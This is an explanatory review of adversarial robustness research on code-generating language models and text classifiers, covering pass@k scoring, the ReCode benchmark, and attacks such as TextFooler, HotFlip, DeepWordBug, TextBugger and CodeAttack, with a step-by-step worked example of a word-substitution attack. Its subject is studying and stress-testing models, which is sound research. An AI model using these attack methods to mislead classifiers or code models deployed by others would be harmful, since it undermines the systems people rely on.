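# Adversarial robustness of natural-language-to-code generation, and why it was studied less than that of text classifiers

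## Code generation and adversarial examples: the basic terms

Code generation means producing a computer program from a description in ordinary language. Researchers long called it program synthesis, and some still do. Today's code generators are large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge collections of text and code to continue a given text. A code generator is robust if it still produces a correct program when a request is reworded without changing its meaning. Researchers who study adversarial robustness deliberately search for rewordings of this kind that make the program wrong.

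Methods for that search were first developed for classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as positive or negative for film reviews. In *ReCode*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) reported that most robustness research on text and code still dealt with classification. They presented their benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks for comparing models, as the first to measure robustness in code generation.

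### A task and its tests

One of their examples is a small task in the programming language Python. A sentence asks for a function that checks whether all the numbers in a list differ from each other. A correct answer needs two lines:

```python
def test_distinct(data):
    return len(set(data)) == len(data)
```

A Python set keeps one copy of each value, so the set is as long as the list exactly when no number repeats. Three calls with known answers come with the task. As Python assert statements, which raise an error if the stated equality is false, they look like this:

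```python
assert test_distinct([1, 5, 7, 9]) == True
assert test_distinct([2, 4, 5, 5, 7, 9]) == False
assert test_distinct([1, 2, 3]) == True
```

The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write. Here it contains the function signature and the docstring. The signature is the line that gives the function's name and inputs. The docstring is a passage in quotation marks below the signature. It explains what the function is for, and here it holds the sentence and the three examples. A prompt can also include helper functions or a half-written solution.

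Two collections of such tasks recur in the literature. HumanEval has 164 hand-written problems, and its prompts consist of a header, a signature and a docstring. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) released it with OpenAI's Codex model in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) has 974 tasks, each with a description that is usually one sentence long, a reference solution and three assert statements. It comes from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* by Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021). As *Dr. Boot* (2025) points out, the MBPP prompt includes the three assert statements, so the model can read the tests its program has to pass.

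Each assert statement is a unit test, which consists of one call to the function and the result it must return. Chen and colleagues count a program as correct if it passes all the unit tests for its task. They prefer this to comparing the program's text with a reference solution, because many different programs do the same job. A function that sorts the list and looks for equal neighbours shares almost no text with the solution above but is just as good. Replacing `==` with `!=` in that solution barely changes the text but flips every answer. The tests are meant to check functional correctness, meaning that the program returns the required output for every permitted input, however it is written.

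Software engineers call the procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978. They call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A set of unit tests with the right stored answers is complete in this sense but seldom sound. For example, a function that just returns `len(data) < 5` passes all three tests above, and when *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added 80 times as many tests to HumanEval, single-sample scores fell by up to 19.3%.

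*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, its output, and the oracle. With a code generator, these parts occur at two levels. At the lower level, the input might be a list of numbers and the output True or False, which the oracle compares with the stored answer. At the upper level, the input is the prompt, the language model takes the place of the program under test, the output is a whole program, and the oracle is the full set of lower-level tests. Robustness research changes the prompt and leaves the lower-level tests as they are.

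### Scoring a generator that varies from run to run

Language models usually pick the next fragment of text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a correct program on one run and a wrong one on the next. Chen and colleagues give three sample problems on which a single attempt by Codex succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The usual score, pass@k, is therefore the estimated chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests, averaged over the tasks.

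One could generate exactly k programs per task and see whether any of them passes, but that estimate is noisy. Chen and colleagues generate a larger number n, count the c programs that pass, and calculate for each task

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k programs that contain no correct one. Suppose a model writes five programs and two of them pass. There are C(5, 2) = 10 ways to pick a pair, and C(3, 2) = 3 of those pairs contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, simply the share of programs that pass.

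The formula with combinations is unbiased. If the true success rate is p, any particular selection of k independent programs consists only of failures with probability (1 − p)^k, so the average share of such selections is also (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues show that taking the 0.4 as the success rate and computing 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64 gives an estimate that is too low on average. In effect, this calculation allows the same failed program to appear twice in a pair.

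Chen and colleagues used n = 200 and values of k up to 100. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one program per problem and 70.2% with 100. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) still uses the formula to score its models. A small k is more informative about robustness than a large one. If a rewording cuts the success rate on a task from 0.9 to 0.2, a programmer who asks once will usually get a wrong program, but pass@100 stays at practically 1.

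### What makes an input adversarial

Adversarial examples became prominent through research on image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made a network misclassify images by adding barely perceptible changes, which they found by maximising the network's prediction error. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described such changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". A perturbation is any small change to an input made to test whether the output gets worse. The definition has changed little since. The standard example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a picture of a panda that the network recognises, next to an almost identical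 picture that it does not.

An adversarial example for a classifier differs only slightly from the original and has the same true label, but receives a different prediction. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, write this as M(x) ≠ M(x′) with ‖x − x′‖ < ε, where M is the model, x the original, x′ the changed input and ε a very small number. The formula doesn't include the true label. Pictures don't need it, because a change that nobody can see cannot turn a panda into another animal. But changing one word of a text can change its meaning. For example, replacing "differ" with "match" in the request for `test_distinct` makes it a request for a different function. A definition for text therefore has to state separately that the meaning stays the same.

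The other half of the formula, M(x) ≠ M(x′), also fails for code generation, because it would count as adversarial every rewording that led to a different but equally good program. Under a workable definition for a generator, the changed prompt stays close to the original and still describes the same task, but the model answers the original with a program that passes the tests and the changed prompt with one that fails them.

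For example, the original sentence in the `test_distinct` task is a clumsy request for a function to "determine whether all the numbers are different from each other are not". Wang and colleagues paraphrased it automatically, by translating it into another language and back, and obtained "Write a Python function to see if all numbers differ from each other", which is the same request in better English. InCoder-6B, an open code model with six billion parameters, had solved the original correctly. Given the paraphrase, it wrote the solution with `!=` in place of `==`. This program fails all three tests, although both prompts included the three examples with their correct answers.

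Wording outside the sentence can also matter. When Wang and colleagues renamed a function from `remove_lowercase` to `removeLowercase`, a purely stylistic change, a larger model, CodeGen-16B-mono, wrote a wrong program instead of a correct one.

If the model samples at random, a single pair of outputs is weak evidence that rewording the prompt changed the result. On the problem that Codex solves with probability 0.17, two runs on the same prompt will produce one success and one failure about 28% of the time. Experimenters can avoid this by having the model always choose the most probable continuation, which makes the output repeatable, or by drawing many programs from each prompt and comparing the pass rates. This difficulty does not arise with a classifier that returns its top-scoring label.

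### Searching for failures, and waiting for them

Goodfellow and colleagues include the word "intentionally" in their definition, but the `test_distinct` paraphrase came from a translation program, and nobody had picked it for its effect on InCoder. Paul and colleagues distinguish research on adversarial robustness, where an adversary tries to force the model into incorrect outputs, from research on operational robustness, where conditions vary without malice. Typos, synonyms and paraphrases that ordinary users produce are natural perturbations, provided that the experimenter chooses them without feedback from the model. An adversarial search tries a change, checks how the model responds, and uses that response to pick the next change.

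An attacker's access to the model determines how much they can observe while searching for an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines standard terms for these levels of access. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals and may only send queries and read the replies. Gray-box attacks fall in between. In practice, an attack usually counts as white-box if it uses the model's weights or its gradients (numbers that show how a small change in the input would change the output). Black-box attackers of classifiers often receive a confidence score with each label, but those attacking a code generator may get only the program, which they can run. Paul and colleagues found perhaps one white-box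 study of code generation, a 2023 study by Zhu and Zhang on GPT-2, which was already four years old.

Tests with natural perturbations estimate how often ordinary changes to the input make a model fail, while adversarial searches look for any change that does. Suppose one in a hundred reasonable paraphrases of a task breaks the model. Five paraphrases drawn at random will include a bad one about 5% of the time, so the model will nearly always look robust on that task. A good search may well find a bad paraphrase, but that won't show how often users would write one. Finding one is enough for someone worried about sabotage, but a company that wants to know how its programmers will fare needs the frequency.

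Most robustness work on code generation concerns natural perturbations. Wang and colleagues limited *ReCode* to changes likely to occur in practice and drew them at random. They left out attacks with model feedback because, they argued, such attacks need more computation and their output is hard to keep natural. The field doesn't always separate natural from adversarial perturbations. Paul and colleagues trace adversarial work on code generation back to a 2021 study by Anand and Kayal, whose "attacks" were five types of rewriting, including synonym replacement and a change of grammatical voice. Classifier researchers would call this a test with preset perturbations, because it doesn't search for the smallest or most damaging change. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) does separate the two, discussing perturbations designed to mislead the model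 and, at greater length, rephrased and reworded instructions. A reader who sees "adversarial" in a title may need to check whether the experimenters used the model's answers to choose their changes.

### Code as input and code as output

The phrase "robustness of code models" is also ambiguous, because it covers systems that have little in common for testing purposes. Some models take code and return a label, such as whether a function contains a security hole, whether two fragments are copies of each other, or who wrote a file. Several of the earlier robustness studies that Wang and colleagues list test models of this type, including work on vulnerability prediction, clone detection and authorship attribution. Other studies on their list test models that take code and return a comment, a summary, a repair or a translation. In this report, a code generator is a model that takes a description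 and returns code.

Models that take code and return a label are easier to test than models that generate code from a description. The rules of the programming language guarantee that certain edits don't change a program's behaviour, such as renaming a variable consistently or, for ordinary numbers, replacing `a < b` with `b > a`. The tester then compares the labels the model gives before and after the edit. When the input is a description, someone has to judge whether a paraphrase asks for the same thing, and the output is a program that has to be run. Evidence that renaming variables can make a vulnerability detector give the wrong label therefore doesn't show how even a similar network would handle a reworded request.

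Some prompts contain both a description and code, as when a programmer asks the model to finish a half-written function. Wang and colleagues perturb either part, by misspelling words in the docstring or by turning a for-loop in the unfinished code into an equivalent while-loop. Only the docstring changes test the model's robustness to variation in natural language, so a score that combines both kinds of change doesn't measure how much the wording of the request mattered.

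## How attacks on text classifiers work

A typical attack on a text classifier replaces a few words with near-synonyms until the classifier changes its label. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced an attack of this kind called TextFooler. The most powerful model it was tested on was a 110-million-parameter version of the language model BERT, trained further for each classification task.

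TextFooler is a black-box attack that relies on the classifier's confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that shows how strongly it favours a label. Given a text X, the attacker looks for a text X′ that meets two conditions:

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X, X′) ≥ ε

F is the classifier, Sim is an automatic measure of how similar two texts are, and ε is the lowest similarity the attacker accepts. The second condition approximates the requirement that the meaning stay the same.

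### Replacing words until the label changes

The attacker first ranks the words by how much they matter to the classifier. They delete one word at a time, submit the shortened text, and measure the word's importance by how far the correct label's score falls. If a deletion changes the predicted label, Jin and colleagues also add the rise in the new label's score. They then remove stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.

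The attacker then starts with the most important word and looks up as many as 50 substitutes for it. These come from a set of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) built so that synonyms lie close together. Jin and colleagues accept only words whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. They discard any substitute that is a different part of speech or makes the whole sentence too different from the original, which they measure with a network that turns sentences into vectors.

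The attacker submits every remaining version to the classifier. If any of them change the label, the attacker chooses the one among those that is most similar to the original, and the attack ends. Otherwise the attacker keeps the substitute that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word.

Take the sentence "A warm, funny film with a clever script" and a classifier that calls it positive with a score of 0.96. All the scores in this example are invented. Deleting each word in turn, and leaving out the stop words, gives this ranking:

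| Deleted word | Score for "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| clever | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| warm | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| script | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| film | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The attacker starts with "funny" and rejects two of its neighbours, "joke" because it is a noun and "strange" because it changes the sentence too much. The score is 0.92 with "amusing", 0.84 with "humorous" and 0.66 with "comical". All three versions are still classified as positive, so the attacker keeps "comical", which lowers the score most, and moves on to "clever". The score is then 0.69 with "ingenious", 0.46 with "shrewd" and 0.41 with "crafty". The last two change the label because they bring the score below 0.5. The attacker picks "shrewd" because that sentence is closer to the original, although "crafty" lowers the score further. The classifier now labels "A warm, comical film with a shrewd script"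 as negative. The attack took 15 queries: one for the original, eight for the deletions (including the stop words) and six for the substitutes.

Jin and colleagues ran their attack on 1,000 test texts from each of several datasets. On single-sentence film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. On longer reviews from the film site IMDB, it fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, although the attack changed only 6.1% of the words. A convolutional network, an older type of model, got every IMDB review wrong after the attack changed 3.5% of the words.

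Most of this damage depended on choosing the right words. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words at random, BERT still labelled 68.3% of the single-sentence reviews correctly. The attack uses the classifier's scores to find the few words that determine the label, and a random test would seldom change enough of them.

### Gradients and misspellings

An attacker who has the model's weights can find the important words without deleting anything. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, did this for a classifier that reads text character by character. They used its loss J, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. For every position in the text, the gradient contains one value for each character that could stand there. Replacing character a with character b changes the loss by approximately

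∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

The attacker computes this difference for every position and character and picks the largest, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Without gradients, comparing every single-character change to a 200-character text with a 70-symbol alphabet would take nearly 14,000 queries. The formula gives only an estimate, so HotFlip searches for several changes that work well together by following the ten most promising sequences of edits in parallel and recomputing the gradient after each edit.

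On news items in four categories, HotFlip made the classifier choose a wrong category with at least 90% confidence in more than 90% of cases. In one case, changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier label a world news item as science and technology. The changes affected people much less, lowering their median accuracy from 87.49% to 85.71%.

Attacks that misspell words can also work without gradients. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) presented DeepWordBug, which scores words much as TextFooler does and then swaps, replaces, deletes or inserts letters in the top-ranked ones. A classifier that works with whole words has a fixed dictionary and treats any word outside it as "unknown", so a single wrong letter can hide the word "terrible" in a review from the classifier, while a person can still read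 it easily.

Using their best scoring method, Gao and colleagues cut the accuracy of a word-based network by 68% of its original value, averaged over eight datasets. Misspelling random words cut it by about 7%. However, the changes could be large, since they allowed up to 30 edits per text and the texts in their news dataset average only 41 words.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) used both kinds of edit in *TextBugger*. For each important word, they tried inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a character with a similar-looking one such as "0" for "o", and replacing the whole word with a related one, and kept whichever edit lowered the score most. They attacked commercial services as well as their own models. On IMDB reviews, TextBugger changed the label given by Amazon's sentiment service in every case while altering 1.2% of the words, and it succeeded in 70.1%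 of cases against Google's. Human readers gave 94.9% of the altered texts their original label, close to the 95.5% of unaltered texts they labelled correctly.

A spelling checker makes misspelling attacks much less effective. When Li and colleagues ran one over the altered IMDB reviews, the attack's success rate against Amazon's classifier fell from 100% to 20.8%. Gao and colleagues found that an automatic corrector raised accuracy from about 15% to 77% when the attack had swapped letters, but only to 34% when it had deleted two letters per word. Word substitutions are harder to undo because the new words are spelled correctly. Li and colleagues found that the checker corrected fewer than 10% of them.

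### Shared tools and ready-made examples

At first, every attack came with its own code, so comparing two attacks meant getting two unrelated programs to work on the same model. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) brought 16 published attacks into one Python toolkit. It builds each attack from four parts: a goal function that checks whether the attack has succeeded, a transformation that generates changes, constraints that reject unsuitable ones, and a search method that determines what to try next. In TextFooler, the goal is any wrong label, the transformation swaps a word for one of its neighbours, the constraints are the part-of-speech and similarity filters, and the search goes through the words in order of importance.

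A researcher could now run a published attack on a new classifier with a few lines of code, or replace just one of the attack's four parts. A second paper about the toolkit's design, also called *TextAttack* (2020), recommends representing any dataset as pairs of an input and its correct output, which is the form classification datasets already have.

*Adversarial GLUE* (2021) made testing even easier by supplying the altered texts, so anyone can score a new model without running an attack. It applied 14 attacks to tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English comprehension tests, and paid crowd workers to check the results. The language models of the time performed poorly on the altered texts.

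A text altered to mislead one model may not mislead another. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT altered IMDB reviews that had fooled a recurrent network, it labelled 87.9% of them correctly, but a direct attack reduced its accuracy to 13.6%. High accuracy on examples made for another model is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than high accuracy under a direct attack.

### Altered texts that change the meaning

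All these success rates count a changed label as a classifier error, but the new label may be right if the attack has changed what the text means. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found that TextFooler and GeneticAttack, an earlier word-substitution attack, often change the meaning. In one film review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which makes a switch from positive to negative reasonable.

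Morris and colleagues showed people pairs of original and altered texts and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They required an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

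Jin and colleagues had also asked human judges and reported a similarity of 0.91 out of 1 for altered film reviews. The difference may be partly due to their question, which was whether two sentences were similar. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if one changed word reverses the meaning.

To test how much TextFooler's success depended on loose filters, Morris and colleagues built a stricter version. Based on human ratings, they set the minimum similarity at 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and they rejected any substitution that introduced a grammatical error. They give the original word threshold as 0.5, while Jin and colleagues give it as 0.7, but the new one is much stricter than either. Average ratings for how well the meaning was preserved rose to between 3.94 and 4.18.

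The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which an attack finds a version that changes the label. BERT's drop from 86.0% to 11.5% on single-sentence reviews, for example, amounts to a success rate of 86.6%. With the strict filters, the rates against BERT collapsed:

| Test texts | TextFooler | With strict filters |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
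| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (single-sentence film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (the same task, more varied texts) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity accounts for most of the change. Removing it raised the success rate on single-sentence reviews from 10.6% back up to 52.9%, while switching off the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%. Ebrahimi and colleagues had the same problem in 2017. When they adapted HotFlip to replace whole words, they set a similarity threshold of 0.8 and allowed at most two replacements. They could create only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the texts that their classifier had labelled correctly.

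Loose filters had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rates were higher than GeneticAttack's, which suggested a better search method. When Morris and colleagues applied the same strict filters to both search methods, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6%), but it needed about 4,430 queries per text, compared with 27 for TextFooler's.

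The objection is convincing for word substitution, and it means that the headline figures from 2019 greatly overstate how easily a harmless change of wording makes BERT misclassify a text. It is weaker for misspellings, which people can mostly still read. It also doesn't show that BERT is robust to rewording in general. A sentence similarity of 0.98 allows little more than swapping an occasional word, and Morris and colleagues leave open how BERT would handle freer paraphrases that keep the meaning.

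The two groups also disagree about whether the altered texts are useful as training data. Jin and colleagues retrained BERT with them, and its accuracy under attack on single-sentence reviews rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with five training runs per dataset and found no significant change. Because results varied so much between runs, Morris and colleagues suspect the earlier gain came from a single lucky run.

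### What the method relies on

Even with good filters, an attack like TextFooler works only under favourable conditions, which classification usually provides:

1. Each text has one correct label, and rewording the text doesn't change it. The attacker can therefore reuse the stored label for every variant. There are exceptions even among classifiers. Replacing "kid" with "girl" hardly changes the tone of a film review, but "a girl is running" no longer follows from "a kid with red hat is running".
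2. The classifier returns a confidence score. In the invented example, "amusing", "humorous" and "comical" all left the label at "positive", and only the score showed that "comical" had brought the attacker closer to changing it. HotFlip uses the gradient for the same purpose.
3. Queries are cheap. TextFooler needed 166 on average to attack BERT on a single-sentence film review and 1,134 on an IMDB review, and each query asks for no more than a label and its score.
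4. The attacker knows at once whether a change has worked, because checking it only means comparing two labels.
5. The model is accurate to begin with. Before the attack, BERT labelled between 86% and 98% of the texts correctly in the five classification datasets that Jin and colleagues used, so nearly every text could serve as a starting point.

Newer methods for generative models can't use some of these. Paul and colleagues still look for the smallest change that causes a failure, but without using a confidence score. They generate many variants of a task description, sort them by their distance from the original, and run the model on them, nearest first, until one fails. They record the distance of that first failure and the largest distance up to which every variant still worked. These two distances can differ because only a limited number of descriptions lie within any given distance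 of the original. For images they coincide, because there is always another image in between.

Their check for failure is also more complicated than comparing two labels. They suggest measuring how much the new output differs from the old one and counting it as wrong if the difference exceeds a limit, which someone has to choose.

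## How small the literature on code generation was, and why

Researchers had been attacking text classifiers for several years when Bielik and Vechev (2020) wrote in *Adversarial Robustness for Code* that the robustness of models for code had "gone largely unnoticed". They meant all models that handle code, including those that only label it. Anand, Kayal and Singh (2021) reported in *On Adversarial Robustness of Synthetic Code Generation* that they had found no tests of neural networks that write programs. In December 2022, Wang and colleagues still called robustness in generation tasks "an uncharted area".

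Authors who say that little research exists on a topic are usually about to present a first study of their own, so their claims need checking. They were roughly right about code generation from natural-language descriptions, but research on the robustness of other code models was already well under way.

### Attacks on models that read code

Bielik and Vechev worked on type inference, in which a model reads a program and predicts the type of each variable and expression, such as number or text. In one of their JavaScript examples, a function receives a colour code as text through a parameter called `hex`. Renaming the parameter to `color` doesn't change any types, but the model then predicts with 90% confidence that the parameter is a number.

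They explain that this is difficult partly because the model takes in the whole program, often hundreds of lines, so one new variable name can affect every prediction it makes. Renaming a variable also changes the input much more than slightly altering a pixel changes a picture. Their remedy lets the model abstain when it is unsure and removes the parts of the program that don't matter for a given prediction. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) report in *Security of Language Models for Code* that this raised robustness from 52% to 67%, with an accuracy of 87%.

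Variable names became a common target because changing them consistently doesn't affect what a program does. ALERT, an attack from 2022, replaces them with names that a programmer might plausibly have chosen. It uses two language models trained on code to suggest names that fit the context, ranks them by similarity to the original, and then searches for a combination that makes the target model fail. This is close to what TextFooler does with the words of a film review. ALERT targeted models that detect vulnerabilities, recognise copied code or identify a program's author, so its success was as easy to check as TextFooler's. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) compared five attacks and found that names chosen from context gave the most natural programs and random names the least.

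Some attacks targeted models that produce code or text rather than labels. *CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2023) targeted models that translate code between programming languages, repair it or summarise it in English. The attack hides one token (a word or symbol) of the input at a time and measures how far the model's scores for its output fall. It then replaces the most influential tokens with suggestions from a code model. Jha and Reddy judged whether an attack had worked by the drop in CodeBLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100 for how closely generated code resembles a reference solution. For summaries they used BLEU, a similar score for text.

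On translation between C# and Java, Jha and Reddy's attack lowered CodeT5's CodeBLEU score from 73.99 to 61.72. It succeeded in 89.3% of cases, with about 37 queries each time. They also tried TextFooler, an attack designed for text classifiers, on the same model. It succeeded in 28.3% of cases, with about 95 queries each time. So a classifier attack could work on a model that outputs code, once somebody had found a measure of success to replace the changed label.

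The weakness of this substitute is that CodeAttack may change what a program does. It may add or remove an operator such as a plus sign, and its filters check that the altered program resembles the original, but not that it behaves the same way. If the behavior changes, a faithful translation of the altered program will also differ from the reference, and the evaluation may count the attack as a success even though the model translated the program correctly.

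*Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Code Pre-trained Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023; a different Chen and Sun) had a more obvious form of this problem. One of its attacks deleted a randomly chosen part of the input program, such as a loop or a branch. CodeT5's average translation score fell from 81.95 to 47.69, but one would expect a lower score when part of the program is missing.

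Both papers describe their subject as code generation. Jha and Reddy use the term for translation, repair and summarisation, and the 2023 paper by Chen and Sun uses it for summarisation and translation. None of these tasks involves describing a program in English and asking a model to write it. A literature search for attacks on "code generation" will therefore return studies of a different problem.

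### Counting the studies

Reviews of the wider field, the security of code models, cover dozens of papers each. Sun's *深度代码模型安全综述* (2024), a review of the security of deep code models, covers 32 papers, Chen and Sun's 2024 review covers 68, and *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) covers 79. These totals include papers on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training, and Yang and colleagues also cover attacks on privacy.

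It is harder to tell how many of the papers deal with generating code from natural-language descriptions, because Yang and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker knows and can do, and Chen and Sun's 2024 review sorts them by strategy. Pan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense Methods for Deep Learning Models*, remark that reviews rarely start from the tasks models perform.

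Du and colleagues do name the tasks. They list 12 attacks on code models that appeared in major conferences and journals between 2020 and 2022. Grouping their entries by task gives the following counts, which add up to more than 12 because some attacks had several targets:

| Task | What the model returns | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying programs by what they do | a label | 4 |
| Summarising or captioning code | a text | 4 |
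| Detecting vulnerabilities | a label | 3 |
| Detecting copied code | a label | 2 |
| Identifying the author | a label | 2 |
| Predicting a method's name | a name | 2 |
| Completing code | code | 1 |
| Searching for code | existing code | 1 |
| Recommending library functions | function names | 1 |
| Writing a program from a description | a program | 0 |

The zero shows that none of the best-known attacks of those years targeted code generation. Some researchers had tried, but the list leaves out their work, including Anand and colleagues' study.

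The 2024 review by Chen and colleagues has a broader scope. Of the first 24 adversarial attacks it describes, two target models that write programs from descriptions. One is from Anand and colleagues' study, and the other is Zhu and Zhang's white-box attack on GPT-2.

*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, a more recent review by Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025), shows a similar gap. It covers 45 papers in which researchers edited programs without changing their behaviour and checked whether a model's output stayed the same. In 62.2% of the papers, researchers tested encoder-only models, which are better suited to analysing text than to writing it. Only 26.7% included decoder-only models, the type behind today's code generators. Asgari and colleagues list code generation among the "completely new tasks" to test next, although elsewhere they name it as a task of the GPT-type models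 in their sample.

The review by Asgari and colleagues covers edits to code, so it would miss a study that only reworded English. Studies are also easy to miss because their terminology varies. Asgari and colleagues found the same kind of test under names such as counterfactual examples, adversarial attacks and obfuscation. They also write that *A survey on robustness attacks for deep code models* (Qu, Huang and Yao, 2024) omitted many relevant papers. Any exact count is therefore doubtful, but studies of generating code from descriptions were a small minority in each of the lists.

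### Earlier and parallel work

Anand and colleagues count WikiSQL, a collection of questions paired with SQL database queries, among the datasets for program synthesis. On that view, a test of any system that turns questions into queries would also be a test of program synthesis. Researchers were testing the robustness of such systems too. Spider-Syn, a test set from 2021, replaces words in questions about databases with synonyms to see whether the system still writes the right query. Dr.Spider followed in 2023 with a broader set of changes.

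Anand and colleagues understandably don't mention Spider-Syn, which came out in the same year as their study. But theirs was therefore not the only work on the problem that year, and ReCode was the first robustness benchmark for code generation only if SQL doesn't count as code.

Seq2Sick, an attack from 2018, already targeted models that translate or summarise text, so the phrase "uncharted area" is too strong for generation in general. Translations are hard to judge, so the attack aimed for something easier to check, such as an output that contained certain keywords.

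The 2022 paper on AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for solving programming-contest problems, included a brief robustness test. Wang and colleagues object that the test tried few kinds of change and allowed the model an unrealistically large number of attempts, which can hide a loss of reliability, as a large k does in pass@k.

In another study from 2022, Liguori and colleagues looked at descriptions of assembly code, the low-level language closest to a processor's own instructions. They took 305 pieces of assembly code with English comments and changed the comments in three ways. They replaced about 10% of the words with synonyms, left out action words such as "define" and "add", or left out words specific to assembly language. Paul and colleagues describe the study as perhaps the earliest work on how well-meaning users vary their descriptions.

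The synonyms test whether the model can handle different wording. The omissions are harder to interpret, because a comment without its verb may no longer contain enough information for anyone to write the right instruction. Liguori and colleagues compared the generated code with a reference solution, using measures such as exact match and edit distance, and checked its syntax and meaning by hand, but they didn't run it.

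Wang and colleagues' claim to be first therefore holds only in a narrower form. ReCode was the first broad robustness benchmark for a general-purpose language that evaluated programs by running them. Others had already tested small or specialised systems, or had included a short test in a paper about something else.

### Why the work came late

Wang and colleagues suggest that research on generated text is scarce because judging it is subjective and hard to quantify. They add that code is a special opportunity because running it gives an objective answer. But if generated code is easier to judge than a translation or a summary, it should have been among the first kinds of generated text that researchers attacked, so it is puzzling that Seq2Sick preceded ReCode by four years.

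The literature was small mainly because it was hard to check whether generated programs were correct. Running a program shows what it does, but checking whether it does what the description asked for requires tests with known answers. Few datasets had them, as Anand and colleagues state. Popular collections such as WikiSQL contained only a description and one program for each task, so a correct program written differently would look wrong.

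Anand and colleagues used the AlgoLisp dataset and knew of only two others with tests. One, Karel, is about programming a robot and contains no natural language. The other, NAPS, has descriptions written by crowd workers, and some of them include meaningless strings such as "abcdabcd".

AlgoLisp was much cleaner, with 100,000 tasks and ten tests for each. But a computer program generated its descriptions, and its vocabulary had only 288 entries. Its tests were also not fully reliable. In 2018, other researchers found that the reference solutions for nearly one task in ten failed the tests, and removing those tasks left 90,153.

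HumanEval and MBPP, both released in 2021, supplied the missing combination of task descriptions written by people, a widely used programming language, and tests that could check any solution. Wang and colleagues built ReCode on these two collections about a year later. The timing fits the explanation that the lack of such collections had kept the literature small, but doesn't prove it.

Models for general programming were probably also too weak to be worth attacking, though this is an inference from the figures. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval at the first attempt, so an attack could start from correct answers to only about 47 of the 164 tasks. Jin and colleagues had more to start from, because BERT classified about 860 of their 1,000 film reviews correctly. But weak models can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy was not an obstacle for small artificial languages such as AlgoLisp,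 where the best earlier system already solved 95.8% of tasks.

Another obstacle was that researchers could not simply reuse the tools built for classifiers. Wang and colleagues write that existing robustness work on classification was "not directly applicable" to code generation. The difficulty shows in how Du and colleagues define a successful attack. For a vulnerability detector, an attack succeeds if the label changes from right to wrong. Many different summaries of a program can be acceptable, so for a summariser an attack succeeds only if the BLEU score falls to zero, meaning that the new summary doesn't match the reference at all. A wrong summary that shares some phrases with the reference therefore counts as a failed attack.

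Unit tests remove this difficulty, because a program either passes them all or it doesn't. The lack of a label was therefore a problem largely because tests were missing too. Attackers also lost the confidence score that guides methods like TextFooler, but Jha and Reddy's work suggests that this was less serious. They instead used the scores that a model assigns to its output tokens, which anyone can get from an open model.

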